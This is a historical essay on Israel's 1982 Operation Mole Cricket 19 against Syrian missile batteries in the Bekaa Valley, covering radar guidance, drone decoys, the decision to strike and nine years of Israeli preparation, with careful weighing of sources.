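# Israel's 1982 Attack on Syrian Air Defences in the Bekaa Valley and Its Lessons for Attacks on Military AI

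## Syria's missile batteries and the contest between aircraft and radar

On 9 June 1982, three days after Israel invaded Lebanon, the Israeli Air Force attacked Syria's surface-to-air missile batteries in the Bekaa Valley, in eastern Lebanon near the Syrian border. The operation, code-named Mole Cricket 19, disabled most of the batteries in about two hours, and Israel lost no aircraft. The batteries were Soviet-made, and missiles of the same types had inflicted heavy losses on the Israeli Air Force in 1973. Air forces have studied the attack ever since as a case of suppression of enemy air defences, the destroying, blinding or deterring of radars and missiles that threaten aircraft. The attack also bears on whether one side in a contest of measure and countermeasure can prepare well enough to win outright or can only gain time, a question that now arises about military systems built on machine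 learning.

### How a battery engages an aircraft

A surface-to-air missile (SAM) battery is a unit of launchers together with the radar that finds targets and guides the missiles. The radar sends out radio waves, an aircraft reflects some of them back, and the delay and angle of the echo give the aircraft's position. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *SA-2 Surface-to-Air Missile* describes a typical North Vietnamese site for the SA-2, the oldest of the three main types that Syria later used in and around Lebanon. The site had six missiles on launchers, control and support vans, and two radars. The acquisition radar, which NATO called Spoon Rest, detected aircraft as far as 70 miles away and passed their positions to the site's computer. The guidance radar, Fan Song, then took over. It could acquire up to four targets before firing, and after launch it guided up to three missiles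 against one of them.

A booster rocket carried the missile up unguided for about six seconds. After that, the radar tracked both the missile and the aircraft, and the ground site sent the missile course corrections by radio. A thread on the Secret Projects forum, *How does S-75 SAM's SNR-75/Fan Song radar works?*, describes two ways of computing these corrections. In the simpler one, the site kept the missile on the straight line from the radar to the aircraft, which required the target's direction but not its distance. In the other, the computer calculated a point ahead of the aircraft and sent the missile there, a shorter path that suited long-range shots. Either way, the crew normally had to keep the guidance radar transmitting until the missile arrived. If the radar stopped transmitting, or lost the target among false signals, the missile flew on without guidance.

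Soviet designers built the SA-2 to hit aircraft at medium and high altitude. It reached 60,000 feet and had an effective range of about 19 miles, but it could not hit anything closer than five miles. The SA-3 had a shorter range and was meant for lower targets. Both normally fired from prepared positions. At an SA-2 site, according to Army Recognition, the command post sat in the middle of the launchers, and the crew and radars could be in vans above ground, dug in, or in concrete bunkers. But North Vietnamese crews could pack up an SA-2 site and move it in about four hours, so a reconnaissance photograph taken in the morning might be out of date by the afternoon.

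The SA-6 was much more mobile, because the whole battery drove on its own tracks and could travel with an army. Weapons and Warfare lists five vehicles: three launchers with three missiles each, a loader, and a radar vehicle, Straight Flush, carrying the acquisition and tracking radars. The radar lit up the target, and the missile homed in on the reflection. Other radars could give the battery early warning, but it relied on Straight Flush for guidance, so destroying that one vehicle left up to nine missiles unguided.

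### Measures, countermeasures and rounds

A battery has to transmit to shoot, and anyone with a suitable receiver can pick up the transmission. Most of the methods on both sides follow from this. Electronic intelligence comes from recording and analysing an opponent's radar signals, including their frequencies, their pulse patterns and how they change as a crew goes from searching to preparing to fire. Jamming means transmitting signals that hide targets from a radar or block radio communication, and it depends heavily on this intelligence. In Australian Aviation's *Sword of David*, an Israeli pilot who attacked Syrian tanks on the Golan Heights in 1973 recalled a new missile that his jammers and radar warning receivers "did not seem to disturb". The missile was almost certainly the SA-6, and the equipment probably failed because it dated from before anyone had properly recorded the SA-6's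 signals.

An air force also cannot jam a signal it still wants to hear, as David Ivry, who commanded the Israeli Air Force in 1982, pointed out in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Bekaa Valley War* (2002).

A decoy is an object made to look like a real target to a sensor or its operator. A drone, an aircraft without a crew (sources from 1982 say "remotely piloted vehicle"), can serve as one. An anti-radiation missile homes in on a radar's emissions, so a crew that switches on its radar to fire also gives the attacker a target. Defenders respond with emission control, which means keeping radars and radios off, or on only briefly, to avoid being located. A battery with its radar off is hard to find but cannot guide a missile, so its crew has to decide whether each aircraft that comes over is worth the risk of exposure.

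A countermeasure round is the period from one side's use of a new method until the other side has an effective answer. In Vietnam, SA-2 crews often left a site before the Americans could assemble a strike force. The Americans responded with the Wild Weasels, aircrews whose job was to identify an active site and attack it at once.

A side wins a round when its method works long enough, while the opponent has no effective answer, to get what it wanted. Winning a battle is different, since numbers, luck or infantry may decide it, and winning a war depends on whether a government achieves its political aims. In June 1967 Israel won all three together. It destroyed much of the Egyptian, Syrian and Jordanian air forces on the ground, and those countries lost around 400 aircraft. Ivry, in *The Air Arm during the Lebanon War 1982*, explains why nobody could repeat this. The defeated air forces built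 more protective shelters than they had aircraft, laid out extra runways, and put their main effort into missiles. The missiles began to make a difference during the War of Attrition with Egypt that followed. When the Egyptian army moved its batteries up to the Suez Canal in August 1970, in breach of a ceasefire, Israel held back because, in Ivry's account, it had no decisive answer to them. Werrell (2005), in *Archie to SAM*, a history of ground-based air defence, wrote that stealth aircraft had changed the balance between attack and defence "for the moment", a qualification that would also apply to the earlier rounds.

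The Israeli Air Force still had no answer to the missiles when Egypt and Syria attacked by surprise in October 1973. It had wanted 48 hours to attack missile sites and air bases before doing anything else, but its pilots had to help stop two invading armies from the first day, well inside missile range. They lost 50 aircraft in about 1,220 sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft) in three days. That is about 4 per cent a sortie, and at that rate an aircraft has little better than a one-in-three chance of surviving 25 sorties. The rate then fell. The CIA's *Israel-Lebanon* (1983) gives 108 losses for the whole war, 74 per cent of them to missiles and guns, with most of these in the first days. The older SA-2 and SA-3 brought down few aircraft, and Army Aviation's *Arab ace in the recent 20 day war* rated the SA-6 the most potent of these weapons. Aircraft were still useful to Israel,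 which won the war, and *The Military Doctrine of the Israeli Air Force* credits air support with helping to hold the Golan until the reserves arrived. But the losses raised doubts about air power that affected the budget. Ivry quotes Ezer Weizman, a former head of the air force, as saying that the missile "bent the wing of the fighter plane", and recalls that money and manpower then went to the ground forces. The air force spent the next nine years working on a way to counter the missiles.

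### Why Syria moved missiles into Lebanon

Syrian troops had been in Lebanon since 1976, during its civil war. Israel tolerated them within limits that became known as "red lines". The CIA's *Military Lessons Learned by Israel and Syria From the War in Lebanon* (1984) includes among these limits no surface-to-air missiles in Lebanon and no interference with Israeli reconnaissance flights. Syria had not formally agreed to them. Simcha Dinitz, a former Israeli ambassador to Washington, said in Time's *The U.S. seeks a solution to the missile confrontation in Lebanon* that he had helped negotiate the terms with the Americans, who were supposed to pass them on to Damascus. The Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, denied that a red line existed.

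On 28 April 1981 Israeli fighters shot down two Syrian helicopters over Lebanon in support of Christian militias allied with Israel. Begin described the helicopters as gunships, but the Israeli military correspondent Zeev Schiff reported that they were transports, and the CIA also says they were carrying troops. On 29 April Syria moved SA-6 batteries into the Bekaa. An Israeli official admitted to Time that Israel had expected the missiles to follow.

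The shootdown explains the timing of the move better than the decision to make it, since the CIA judged that Syria had planned the deployment beforehand. According to Ivry, the military motive was to substitute missiles for Syrian fighters, which had lost so often to Israeli ones over Lebanon that they mostly stayed on their own side of the border. Syria probably had political motives too. It placed its launchers in the open beside the Beirut–Damascus highway, without camouflage, whereas a commander who cared only about protecting troops would have hidden them. A British intelligence specialist told Time that it was hard to take such a display too seriously. One theory at the time was that President Hafez al-Assad wanted to improve his standing at home and end his isolation among Arab governments.

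By 11 May, Begin counted five SA-6 batteries in Lebanon and four more on the border, along with two batteries each of SA-2s and SA-3s, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Begin tells US 'get Syria's SAM missiles our or else'*. The evidence on how much they hampered Israel is more mixed than the speeches of that month suggest. Papers Past's *Begin seeks Labour aid to defuse crisis* described Israeli air activity over Lebanon as seriously limited, and Israel soon lost its third reconnaissance drone of the crisis, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Syrians down Israeli drone*. But Ivry, who had no reason to play down the threat, later wrote only that the missiles "narrowed somewhat" his freedom of action in the east. Western experts were surprised by the strength of Israel's protests, because the United States had supplied electronic equipment against the SA-6 during the 1973 war. Israel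 replied that any threat to reconnaissance of Palestinian positions was intolerable.

### Why Israel waited, and why it stopped waiting

Israel nearly attacked at once. Prime Minister Begin told parliament that the air force had planned to bomb the batteries three times on 30 April, and that bad weather had stopped it each time. On 1 May his government agreed to American secretary of state Alexander Haig's request to allow time for diplomacy. Israel waited longer after a friendly letter from President Reagan on 5 May, and an American envoy, Philip Habib, began travelling between the capitals.

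According to National Security Council papers in the Reagan Library's *Lebanon May 1981 (2)*, the first American aim was to prevent fighting between Israel and Syria. Another was to protect the peace treaty between Israel and Egypt, which was still being carried out in Sinai, from the crisis. Pentagon representatives showed considerable support for one option, an ultimatum to Israel backed by a refusal to replace any equipment it lost in Lebanon. But Douglas Feith, on the council's staff, argued that a decisive Israeli victory could benefit the United States by weakening both Syria and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO).

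Israel had reasons of its own to wait. Under the treaty it was to leave Sinai in 1982, and Ivry told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the political situation was "very delicate". He was also about to send aircraft to destroy the Osirak nuclear reactor in Iraq, which they did on 7 June 1981. The treaty, the reactor and American pressure explain the delay much better than the weather, which accounts for only a day or so. In July, heavy fighting across the Lebanese border ended in a ceasefire, and the missiles received less attention. JTA's *Crisis over Syrian missiles seems to have been placed on back burner* reported that by the end of the month a State Department spokesman would not confirm that their removal had been an American goal.

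Israel completed its withdrawal from Sinai on 25 April 1982. According to Gordon's *Israeli invasion sequels*, some observers thought that only wet ground and American pressure not to endanger that withdrawal had held back an invasion of Lebanon until then. On 3 June gunmen shot the Israeli ambassador in London, and on 6 June the Israeli army crossed the border into Lebanon. The CIA believed that Israel had planned the invasion for at least two years. Israel aimed to stop PLO rocket and artillery fire on its north, destroy the PLO's organisation in Lebanon, and install a government in Beirut that would sign a peace treaty. It never achieved the last of these.

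How far the army meant to advance determined whether the batteries were an obstacle. Clary (1988), in *The Bekaa Valley*, a case study for the US Air Force's staff college, describes three plans in circulation. The first was a 40-kilometre advance against the PLO that avoided the Syrians, the second continued to Beirut, and the third was a war against both the PLO and Syria. Civilian leaders generally preferred the first, but the defence minister, Ariel Sharon, wanted the third, and the invasion came to resemble it. As the troops moved north, the aircraft and helicopters supporting them came closer to the range of the Bekaa missiles. By the end of the second day, Clary writes, Sharon had convinced the government that the missiles threatened aircraft west of the valley and would hinder the advance on Beirut. That was true, but Israel had tolerated the same batteries for thirteen months, and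 much of the urgency came from the choice of objective.

The batteries belonged to the Syrian armed forces, so attacking them might start the war with Syria that most of the government wanted to avoid. Ivry had ordered his pilots to break off pursuits rather than cross into Syria. After the first clashes with Syrian troops on Monday 7 June, the army's Northern Command asked for a strike on the missiles the next day. Ivry recommended waiting another 24 hours, because he had learned that Syria was about to rearrange its air defences, and Sharon agreed. Northern Command also thought it could reach the Beirut–Damascus road by Tuesday without the strike.

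That night Syria moved five more SA-6 batteries from the Golan Heights into Lebanon, adding to the 14 already in the Israeli plan. Ivry welcomed the move because it gave him more targets and, as he read it, less reason to fear the consequences of hitting them. The batteries had covered the approach to Damascus, and Syria was unlikely to have moved them if it expected a general war. On Tuesday the ground fighting with the Syrians grew worse and the Israeli army fell short of its goals. That night Israel's commanders agreed to recommend the attack, and the cabinet approved it shortly after ten the next morning.

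## How drones made the batteries reveal themselves

By the time the cabinet approved the attack, the Israeli Air Force knew where the batteries were. Its drones had followed them all morning, and David Ivry told Air & Space Forces Magazine that having this information was one of his conditions for going ahead. Israel still needed the Syrian crews' radar signals, because its anti-radiation missiles and jammers depended on them, and a picture of a parked radar van does not show whether the radar works. So the air force used drones to get the crews to switch on their radars when it suited the attackers.

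### The crew's dilemma

A crew that detected approaching aircraft could stay silent and leave the troops it was protecting open to bombing, or transmit and risk losing its radar. A silent battery still has some value if the enemy doesn't know where it is, because pilots must then avoid a large area. Most of the Syrian crews had lost that benefit because, according to Clary, they had kept their SA-6s, a system built to move, dug in for over a year.

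A small calculation shows what the choice depended on. Its numbers are invented, and no crew would have worked it out on paper, but every crew had to make some judgement of this kind. A crew gains by transmitting if

(share of contacts that are aircraft) × (hit chance) × (aircraft value) > (chance of losing the radar) × (radar value)

Suppose the crew believes that eight in ten contacts are aircraft. It has a 0.2 chance of hitting an aircraft it fires at, and it thinks transmitting carries a 0.1 chance of losing its radar. It values an aircraft and a radar at 10 each. The expected gain is 0.8 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.6 and the expected loss is 0.1 × 10 = 1.0, so the crew transmits. If only one in ten contacts is an aircraft and the rest are decoys, the expected gain is 0.2 and the crew should not transmit. With these values, transmitting is worthwhile only when more than half of the contacts are aircraft.

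The attacker can also change the other side of the comparison. A 0.1 chance of losing the radar might be a fair guess on an ordinary day, when a reconnaissance drone comes over and goes home again. It is much too low if strike aircraft are already in the air, waiting for radars to come on. Say the true chance is then 0.6:

| | What the crew believes | Mostly decoys | Mostly decoys, with a strike force waiting |
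|---|---|---|---|
| Share of contacts that are aircraft | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Expected gain from transmitting | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance of losing the radar | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Expected loss from transmitting | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Better choice | Transmit | Stay silent | Stay silent |

With the strike force waiting, a crew would be making a mistake by transmitting even if every contact were a real aircraft, because it would gain only 2.0 and lose 6.0. The decoys were still useful because they could provoke the radars without putting pilots at risk. Without them, real aircraft would have had to fly in first, and each one that a crew fired at would have run the 0.2 risk of a hit.

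This calculation leaves out many factors, most importantly the crew's orders. A commander determined to protect the army might value an aircraft at 40 instead of 10. His crews would then be right to transmit even against a waiting strike force, if most of the contacts were real (0.8 × 0.2 × 40 = 6.4). Only the decoys, by reducing the share of real contacts, would then make transmitting a bad decision.

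When the attack opened at 14:00, the Syrians sent all their airborne fighters east to land, and within five minutes none was in the air. Ivry writes in *Airpower in 20th Century* that they wanted the batteries to fire at anything in the sky without having to identify it first. He also thought their successes in 1973 had led them to expect a great deal from their missiles. This is an opponent's reading, but it fits what the Syrians did. Clearing the sky protected Syrian pilots from their own missiles, but it also removed a check at which someone might have asked whether the contacts were aircraft at all.

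Crews could also try to tell drones from fighters by sight. Clarke (1983) and nine other officers at the US National War College wrote in *The 1982 Israeli War in Lebanon* that the drones approached from the south and west with the bright afternoon sun behind them. The glare hampered the batteries' optical sights and made the crews depend on radar, which made decoys harder to recognise and kept the radars transmitting for longer. Clary also mentions the sun, but he probably took the point from Clarke's study, because his page references match it. The effect may have been modest, because at three o'clock in June the sun over Lebanon is still about 45 degrees above the horizon, much higher than a distant drone would appear.

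Once the first radars had been destroyed, the surviving crews understood the risk of switching on, and Clarke reports that they chose not to use the radars that still worked. Clary calls this "the ultimate act of futility". That is harsh, because by the calculation above the crews were now making the right choice for their own radars, though it left the Israelis in control of the sky. Ivry writes in *Airpower in 20th Century* that his staff took the absence of radar emissions as a sign that the batteries were dead, but a battery whose crew had switched off to survive would have looked the same. By late July American analysts were describing silence as a useful Syrian method. According to the CIA's *Probable Syrian Counter-Antiradiation Missile Tractics Syria-Lebanon Border SAM Site S25*, Syria could improve its batteries' chances by continuing to deny Israel the "fingerprints" of its tracking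 and guidance radars.

### Three jobs for drones

Drones did three jobs over the Bekaa: some imitated attacking aircraft, some picked up radar signals and passed them on, and some watched the sites by television. Popular accounts tend to say that "drones" fooled the Syrians, as if one kind of machine had done all three. A decoy has to look large on radar and fly fast, and it doesn't need to come back. A drone that carries a receiver or a camera should look as small as possible and stay up for hours.

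Making a small object look large to radar is fairly easy. *History of UAV Development in IAI & Road Ahead*, by Tsach, Chemla and colleagues at Israel Aircraft Industries, describes an early decoy that the company began developing at the end of 1973 for launch from a combat aircraft. It carried a lens that focused radar waves and sent them back towards the radar, so that the echo resembled an aircraft's. The decoy had no engine, so the designers put a fibreglass skin over a heavy lead casting to make it glide at an aircraft's speed. It first flew a month after the project started, and the company built about eight before the programme ended "for various reasons".

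The Israeli Air Force had used decoys before 1982. Oded Erez, who became its head of intelligence in 1977, recalls in *Airpower in 20th Century* that it bought a few American Chukar target drones as decoys in 1972. In the 1973 war, its first drone squadron lost most of its aircraft, some on reconnaissance and many on what he calls "suicide missions" to draw missiles. After the war, the squadron fitted Chukars with cameras and found that guns and missiles did not bring them down, because they were small and fast and flew low. From the mid-1970s, Erez writes, the air force worked on missions in which one or several drones performed different tasks.

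Clary names two purpose-built decoys used in 1982, the air-launched Samson and the ground-launched Delilah, and says that on radar they resembled attacking aircraft in both speed and appearance. He took this from RAND's *Moscow's Lessons from the 1982 Lebanon Air War*, a 1984 report by Benjamin Lambeth mainly about Soviet impressions of the fighting, which makes it a rather indirect source for the names of Israeli equipment. The use of decoys is better supported. Clarke and his colleagues finished their study within ten months of the attack and drew on interviews with American and Israeli officials. They describe a large force of gliding and powered drones with electronically enhanced echoes, though they name no types.

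Other writers say the reconnaissance drones, the Scout and the Mastiff, acted as the decoys. IRSEM's *6 juin 1982, l'intervention de drones israéliens* (2025), a French military history, says the same drones scouted the batteries and imitated the radar signature of aircraft. This is harder to believe as an account of the main deception. The Scout weighed 320 pounds at take-off and had a wingspan of four metres, according to Tsach and colleagues. A reflector could have given it a fighter's echo, but it was slower than a fighter, and a radar that measures position repeatedly also measures speed. Clary thinks the slow drones probably attracted no more attention than they had over the previous year, and that the fast decoys provoked the missiles. Some search radar crews may still have looked at a Scout.

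Clary also gives the two reconnaissance types different jobs. He says the Mastiff carried a stabilised television camera and a panoramic camera, while the Scout carried equipment to pick up radar emissions. But Pride, in *IAI Scout UAV*, a page about the Scout in the Israeli Air Force Museum, describes a television camera in a central turret, and the manufacturer's engineers say they designed the Scout for surveillance. The most likely explanation is in Missilery.info's *Attack of "Cube" SAM by UAV*, which describes different fittings for these drones: a television camera, radar reflectors, or a receiver and relay. If that is right, a drone's job depended on what the ground crew had fitted that day, and we can infer little from its model.

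Sending back television pictures is the best documented of the drones' three jobs, because Ivry, who was in command, described it himself. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he had only one squadron of drones, which he thought too few and which could do little at night, but it was enough to keep at least two in the air at all times. Their video let his staff follow the batteries that moved. IRSEM also reports that two drones were constantly in the air, and says the squadron had 20 Scouts. Rafael Eitan, the Israeli chief of staff, likewise credited small drones with finding the batteries before the war. AIN (2015), an aviation news outlet, stresses that the Scout and Mastiff reported in real time, whereas crewed reconnaissance aircraft had to bring their film home.

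Some enthusiastic accounts of the drones contain errors. The introduction to the section on drones in *Airpower in 20th Century* credits their images with helping Israel to neutralise the Syrian defences completely, but the same paragraph wrongly says that Syrian batteries fired from Lebanon in 1973, eight years before Syria moved any there.

### From decoy to strike aircraft

Clary noted in 1988 that Israel had not declassified the operation. The CIA released its 1984 memorandum on the war in 2021 but blacked out most of the pages on air defence. The following account of a single signal's path is therefore a rough reconstruction, mostly from Clary and Clarke.

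A decoy flies towards the valley. When a Syrian search radar sweeps across it, its enhanced echo looks like a fighter to the operator. An SA-6 crew then turns on its Straight Flush radar to track the decoy and guide a missile. Unlike the sweeping search beam, the tracking beam stays on its target, so anyone with a receiver can tell that the crew is preparing to fire.

A second drone, further back, picks up the transmission, and can do so from too far away for the radar to detect it. The radar relies on an echo, which travels out and back and weakens with the fourth power of the distance. The signal reaching the drone travels only one way and weakens with the square. If the distance doubles, the drone receives a quarter of the power it did before, while the radar receives a sixteenth. A small drone with a weak echo can therefore collect signals in relative safety.

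The drone can do little with the radar signals on board, so it relays them by radio to a ground station or a larger aircraft. According to Clary, a converted Boeing 707 played the main part in this, with equipment that could both analyse radar signals and jam them. Operators could identify the type of radar by comparing the incoming frequency with those Israel had recorded before the war. Another drone's television camera showed what was at the site. From the signal and the picture together, the commander could tell that a particular battery was there and that its radar was working.

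According to Clary, the commander then waited until the Syrian radars were fully active and the batteries had begun their first reload. A crew that had fired its loaded missiles at decoys could not fire again until the loader vehicle had replaced them. The 707 then switched from analysing signals to jamming them. F-4 Phantoms, which had flown in fast and low behind the hills while the crews were busy with the drones, fired anti-radiation missiles at the radars. Jamming spoils the picture on a crew's screen but does not stop its radar from transmitting, so the missiles could still home in on it. Afterwards, television pictures helped the commander see which sites needed another attack.

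Clarke says the drones set out at 15:00 local time, an hour after the attack began by Ivry's account. The discrepancy is more likely to be a mistake or a difference in time zones than a sign that Israel bombed for an hour before the decoys arrived, because every account that mentions decoys says they went in first.

The role of the E-2C Hawkeye, an American-built radar aircraft, is in more serious doubt. In a popular version of the chain, a Scout passes the signal to an E-2C off the coast, which analyses it together with the 707. The E-2C had suitable equipment, including passive receivers that Clary credits with detecting and classifying signals up to 500 miles away. It was also prominent in the press from the start. Time's *Lebanon Invasion* reported that Israel had four, each able to track 250 aircraft. But Ivry admits in *Airpower in 20th Century* that Israel publicised the E-2C's success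 as a cover story for other air activity, and that some countries came to see the aircraft as the main reason for the victory. He adds that it was designed for use over the sea and had many difficulties over land. The Hawkeyes certainly helped to direct the air battle, but the evidence that they helped to find the missile radars is weaker, and some of it may come from the cover story.

Ivry's own chapter on the attack never mentions drones, but this omission is not strong evidence against the drone story, because he says openly that Israel did its best to conceal its means. In the magazine interview, he describes how drones followed the batteries. Rebecca Grant, who wrote the article, also says that drones went in first to make the Syrians turn on their radars, but she does not attribute this to him. Clarke's interviews with officials remain better evidence for the decoys than anything Ivry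 says in either source.

### The report of 57 missiles

Accounts of the deception often add that the Syrians fired 57 SA-6 missiles and hit nothing. The figure usually comes from Lambeth, and later writers repeat it without saying who counted. It could be right, since Clarke estimates that the Syrians had 40 to 60 SA-6 launchers with 180 missiles ready to fire. But 57 would be a little under a third of those missiles, which conflicts with Clary's statement that the crews launched most of their available missiles at the drones. At least one of the two claims must be wrong, unless Clary was counting only the batteries that the decoys approached.

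The number also equals three missiles for each of 19 batteries. One SA-6 launcher carries three missiles, and 19 is the usual count of batteries, though some of those had SA-2s or SA-3s. This may be a coincidence, or somebody may have calculated the figure instead of counting launches.

"Without effect" is also ambiguous. If it means that no missile hit an Israeli aircraft, it agrees with the other accounts of the attack. If it means that no missile hit anything, it is doubtful, because decoys are meant to be shot at. IRSEM says that enemy fire destroyed only one drone in four months of war, but it probably means reconnaissance drones, which the squadron expected to get back. Even 57 misses would not alone prove that the deception had worked. If crews normally needed 50 missiles to bring down one aircraft, there would be about a one in three chance that all 57 would miss.

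Figures like this can be wrong, as one from 1973 shows. NOVA's *Firebee 1241 (Israel)* says that Egypt fired its entire stock of 43 surface-to-air missiles at Israeli Firebee drones, which evaded 32 of them and destroyed the other 11 with anti-radiation missiles. Egypt had well over a hundred missile batteries, so 43 missiles cannot have been its entire stock, and anti-radiation missiles attack radars on the ground, not missiles in flight. Perhaps the Firebees destroyed 11 radars and someone misread a note. Erez, who had helped to start the drone programme, remembered heavy losses among the decoys.

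## Nine years of Israeli preparation

Provoking the radars was useful only because the Israeli Air Force could then find, jam and attack many batteries at once. It had been working on this ability since the end of the 1973 war. David Ivry, who had commanded the air force since October 1977, describes the effort in *Airpower in 20th Century*, but he was writing about his own success. Meir Finkel, a retired Israeli brigadier general, gives far more detail in *Force Design for Operation "Mole Cricket 19" (1973-1982)* (2019), using air force documents from the army's archive and interviews with officers who had done the work. Most of these officers also had reason to be proud of it. Much of the record is still closed, and the Jerusalem Post's *Operation Mole Cricket 19* (2016), another collection of participants' memories, notes that the details remain classified.

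### The document of January 1974

On 30 January 1974, three months after the war, the air force summarised its lessons in a document approved by its commander, Benny Peled. According to Ivry in *Airpower in 20th Century*, the chapter on weapons included a requirement for a "surface-to-air missile operation system", with the emphasis on "system" because an accurate new weapon would also need intelligence, command and control, communications and training that worked with it. Finkel quotes the same requirement but takes it from Ivry, so he does not independently confirm it.

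The failures of 1973 explain the requirement. Finkel attributes the worst of them, an attack on the Syrian batteries on the Golan Heights, to a dangerous approach route and outdated intelligence, as the batteries had moved. Better bombs would not have helped crews who were sent to the wrong place. The war also showed the value of coordination. Eliahu Yitzhaki, who later headed the air force's electronic warfare branch, told The Jerusalem Post about a low-level attack near the Suez Canal in which missiles or guns hit all four aircraft. The air force then planned the next operation with the jamming specialists, and every aircraft came back undamaged. Two more such operations went well before the war ended, giving the planners a small sample of successes to build on.

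Many pilots thought the air force should avoid fighting the missiles directly and learn to bomb other targets in spite of them. Aviem Sela, then a major in the branch that planned attacks, met strong opposition when he argued for attacking the missiles to hundreds of reservists in January 1975. In a booklet that month he told pilots to choose routes that avoided detection, to break the radar's lock by manoeuvring and dropping chaff (strips that reflect radar waves), and then to hit the radar. He added central control and electronic warfare only later that year. The 1974 document had listed the right elements, but nobody yet knew how to combine them.

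Some of the work that followed went into finding weaknesses in the Syrian defences, but much more went into making sure that the Israelis could exploit a known weakness reliably against many batteries at once. The Israelis also prepared for their own methods to fail, or for the Syrians to do something unexpected.

### Finding the signals and the batteries

The most useful weakness was how the Syrian crews behaved. Clary writes that they switched on their radars often and used more radars than they needed in practice engagements. Israeli drones recorded the exact frequencies. Air & Space Forces Magazine, citing a book by the journalist Seymour Hersh, adds that clandestine operations in May 1982 produced further data on frequencies and radar coverage. According to Finkel, the United States had also built a simulator of the SA-6, and a few months before the war it agreed to let the Israeli Air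 Force visit it.

Recorded signals showed what kind of radar was transmitting, but not exactly where it was. At 60 kilometres, a one-degree error in the measured direction moves the estimated position by about a kilometre. The air force therefore also needed photographs, which in 1973 had taken many hours to reach pilots. A reconnaissance aircraft had to land, interpreters at one base had to study the film, and a light aircraft and a jeep sometimes carried the prints to a pilot waiting on the runway.

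Sela and engineers from Rafael, Israel's weapons development authority, pointed the television camera from a guided bomb at the finished photograph and transmitted the picture. Sela recalled that this cut the delay after landing from hours to minutes. Finkel, correcting Sela, writes that the engineers never managed to send the picture straight to the cockpit before the war, so it went to the command post and the squadrons. Each crew also carried a booklet of numbered aerial photographs overlaid with a grid, so a controller could radio a battery's new position to aircraft already in the air as a page and a square.

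Drones then checked whether the photographs were still correct, which allowed Ivry to insist on knowing the position of every battery on the morning of the attack.

### The command cell

In 1974 Amos Amir, the head of operations, took over a room one floor below the air force commander's post in Tel Aviv for a single cell that would receive all the information about the batteries and direct every attack on them. The cell had a commander, an intelligence officer, an air controller, an electronic warfare officer and planners who each specialised in a different enemy missile brigade. Until then, the air force had always controlled everything from one centre.

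The first exercise, in early 1975, failed. A ground unit drove around near Dimona, in the Negev desert, imitating a Syrian battery, and the cell tried to track it by hand. Sela and Yitzhak Ben Israel, a captain in operations research, concluded that they needed a computer. The air force's computer unit estimated that the project would take five years and 200 people, and their superior rejected it. They then went to the Weizmann Institute, a civilian research centre, where the chief programmer, Menachem Kraus, offered to build a prototype in three weeks. The system, which Ben Israel named Periscope, ended up taking about six months.

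Peled came to see it in the summer of 1975, on a day when the power failed and the computer crashed. He waited an hour, watched it work, and said he wanted exactly that the next morning. The first large exercise with Periscope used borrowed screens, three of which had been ordered for a health fund. The system printed its data every five minutes in case the computer crashed again, until the paper filled the controllers' desks and they asked for the printing to stop.

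Periscope allowed one cell to track dozens of moving batteries and assign aircraft to them, which people with a board and markers had failed to do for a single battery. It did not reveal anything new about Syrian radars. The attack of 9 June did not need all of this capacity. Yonatan Lerner, who had led the cell's intelligence team, told Finkel that the exercises had been harder than the attack, because in 1982 the batteries stayed where they were. During exercises, a new data link for the intelligence team caused such a bottleneck that Lerner sent it back to its designers, and the team went to war without one.

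The cell moved into a new command post in April 1982 and began exercising there at once. For the attack, Ivry put Sela in charge of the cell and directed the fighters himself. Ivry writes in *Airpower in 20th Century* that the cell did not know about the air battle going on at the same time. He had wanted its staff to work as they did in a peacetime drill.

### Weapons, decoys and chaff

In 1972 Rafael began work on a glide bomb with a television camera in its nose, so that a navigator could steer it from beyond the range of air-defence missiles. The 1973 war made this an emergency project, and the air force had a hundred of the bombs by August 1975. The air force already had the American Shrike, an anti-radiation missile, for attacking radars. Within weeks of the war, Israeli engineers added a rocket motor to the Shrike and mounted it on a tank chassis, so that ground troops could fire it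 at radars 60 kilometres away. They went from the idea to a demonstration in less than a week.

A newer missile, in service from 1977, stored a radar's location and kept flying towards it after the crew switched the radar off. This weakened the most obvious defence against anti-radiation missiles, but it did not help against a radar that the crew had never switched on.

Sela told Finkel that two types of American decoy, bought in a hurry, failed completely in tests. The air force also had its Chukar drones, but their jet engines made them expensive to lose, so it developed the gliding Samson. Finkel cites the air force's own draft history for the use of dozens of Samsons in the 1982 war, which is much better evidence for this decoy than Clary had. The decoys' original purpose was more modest than the one they became famous for. They were meant to protect reconnaissance aircraft, which had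 to photograph the batteries before an attack without the jamming planned for the attack itself.

The work on chaff is the clearest example of a low-cost experiment exposing a weakness. The air force had built a copy of an SA-3 battery near Haifa, using parts captured in 1973. Sela sat inside while a Hercules transport aircraft flew over the sea in front of him. Flight cadets on board loaded cartons of chaff onto conveyor belts, which carried the cartons to a machine that cut them open before they fell from the aircraft. The chaff badly disrupted the radar picture. It also cut off the area's electricity, because some strips were long enough to bridge power lines. The air force settled its full method for using chaff only after another trial in 1980.

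### Rehearsals

By 1978 the air force had the command cell, the computer, the glide bomb and the newer anti-radiation missile, so it spent much of the nine years practising and improving. From the mid-1970s until the war, it held a large exercise every four months that dealt wholly or partly with missile batteries. In some exercises, real aircraft flew against an imitation enemy. In others, the organisers fed reports to the intelligence team, the cell sent out imaginary aircraft, and the organisers checked whether those aircraft would have hit the right place.

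Aircrews trained separately. To practise with a television-guided bomb, a Phantom crew had to fly towards the target as if their aircraft were the bomb, with the navigator telling the pilot how to steer. In 1978 twelve navigators went to the United States to use a simulator instead, and such visits continued until 1982. Sela also persuaded a base commander to build a full-size model of an SA-6 battery. Air & Space Forces Magazine says crews made practice attacks on dummy sites in the Negev for months before the operation, and that the air force also rehearsed jamming radio communications. Clary dates the rehearsals against dummy SA-6 sites to the thirteen months before the invasion, roughly as long as the missiles had been in Lebanon.

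Phantom crews also practised on the real batteries, flying their attack profiles against them without releasing weapons, and headquarters recorded who had done it. Ivry told Finkel that in 1978 he had ordered every graduate of advanced training to make at least one such flight against SA-2s and SA-3s in the Bekaa. The year or the place must be wrong, since Syria moved its missiles into Lebanon only in 1981, but early flights may have faced batteries across the border in Syria. Ivry sent young pilots over Lebanon because he thought they would be less nervous in war if they had already crossed Israel's border.

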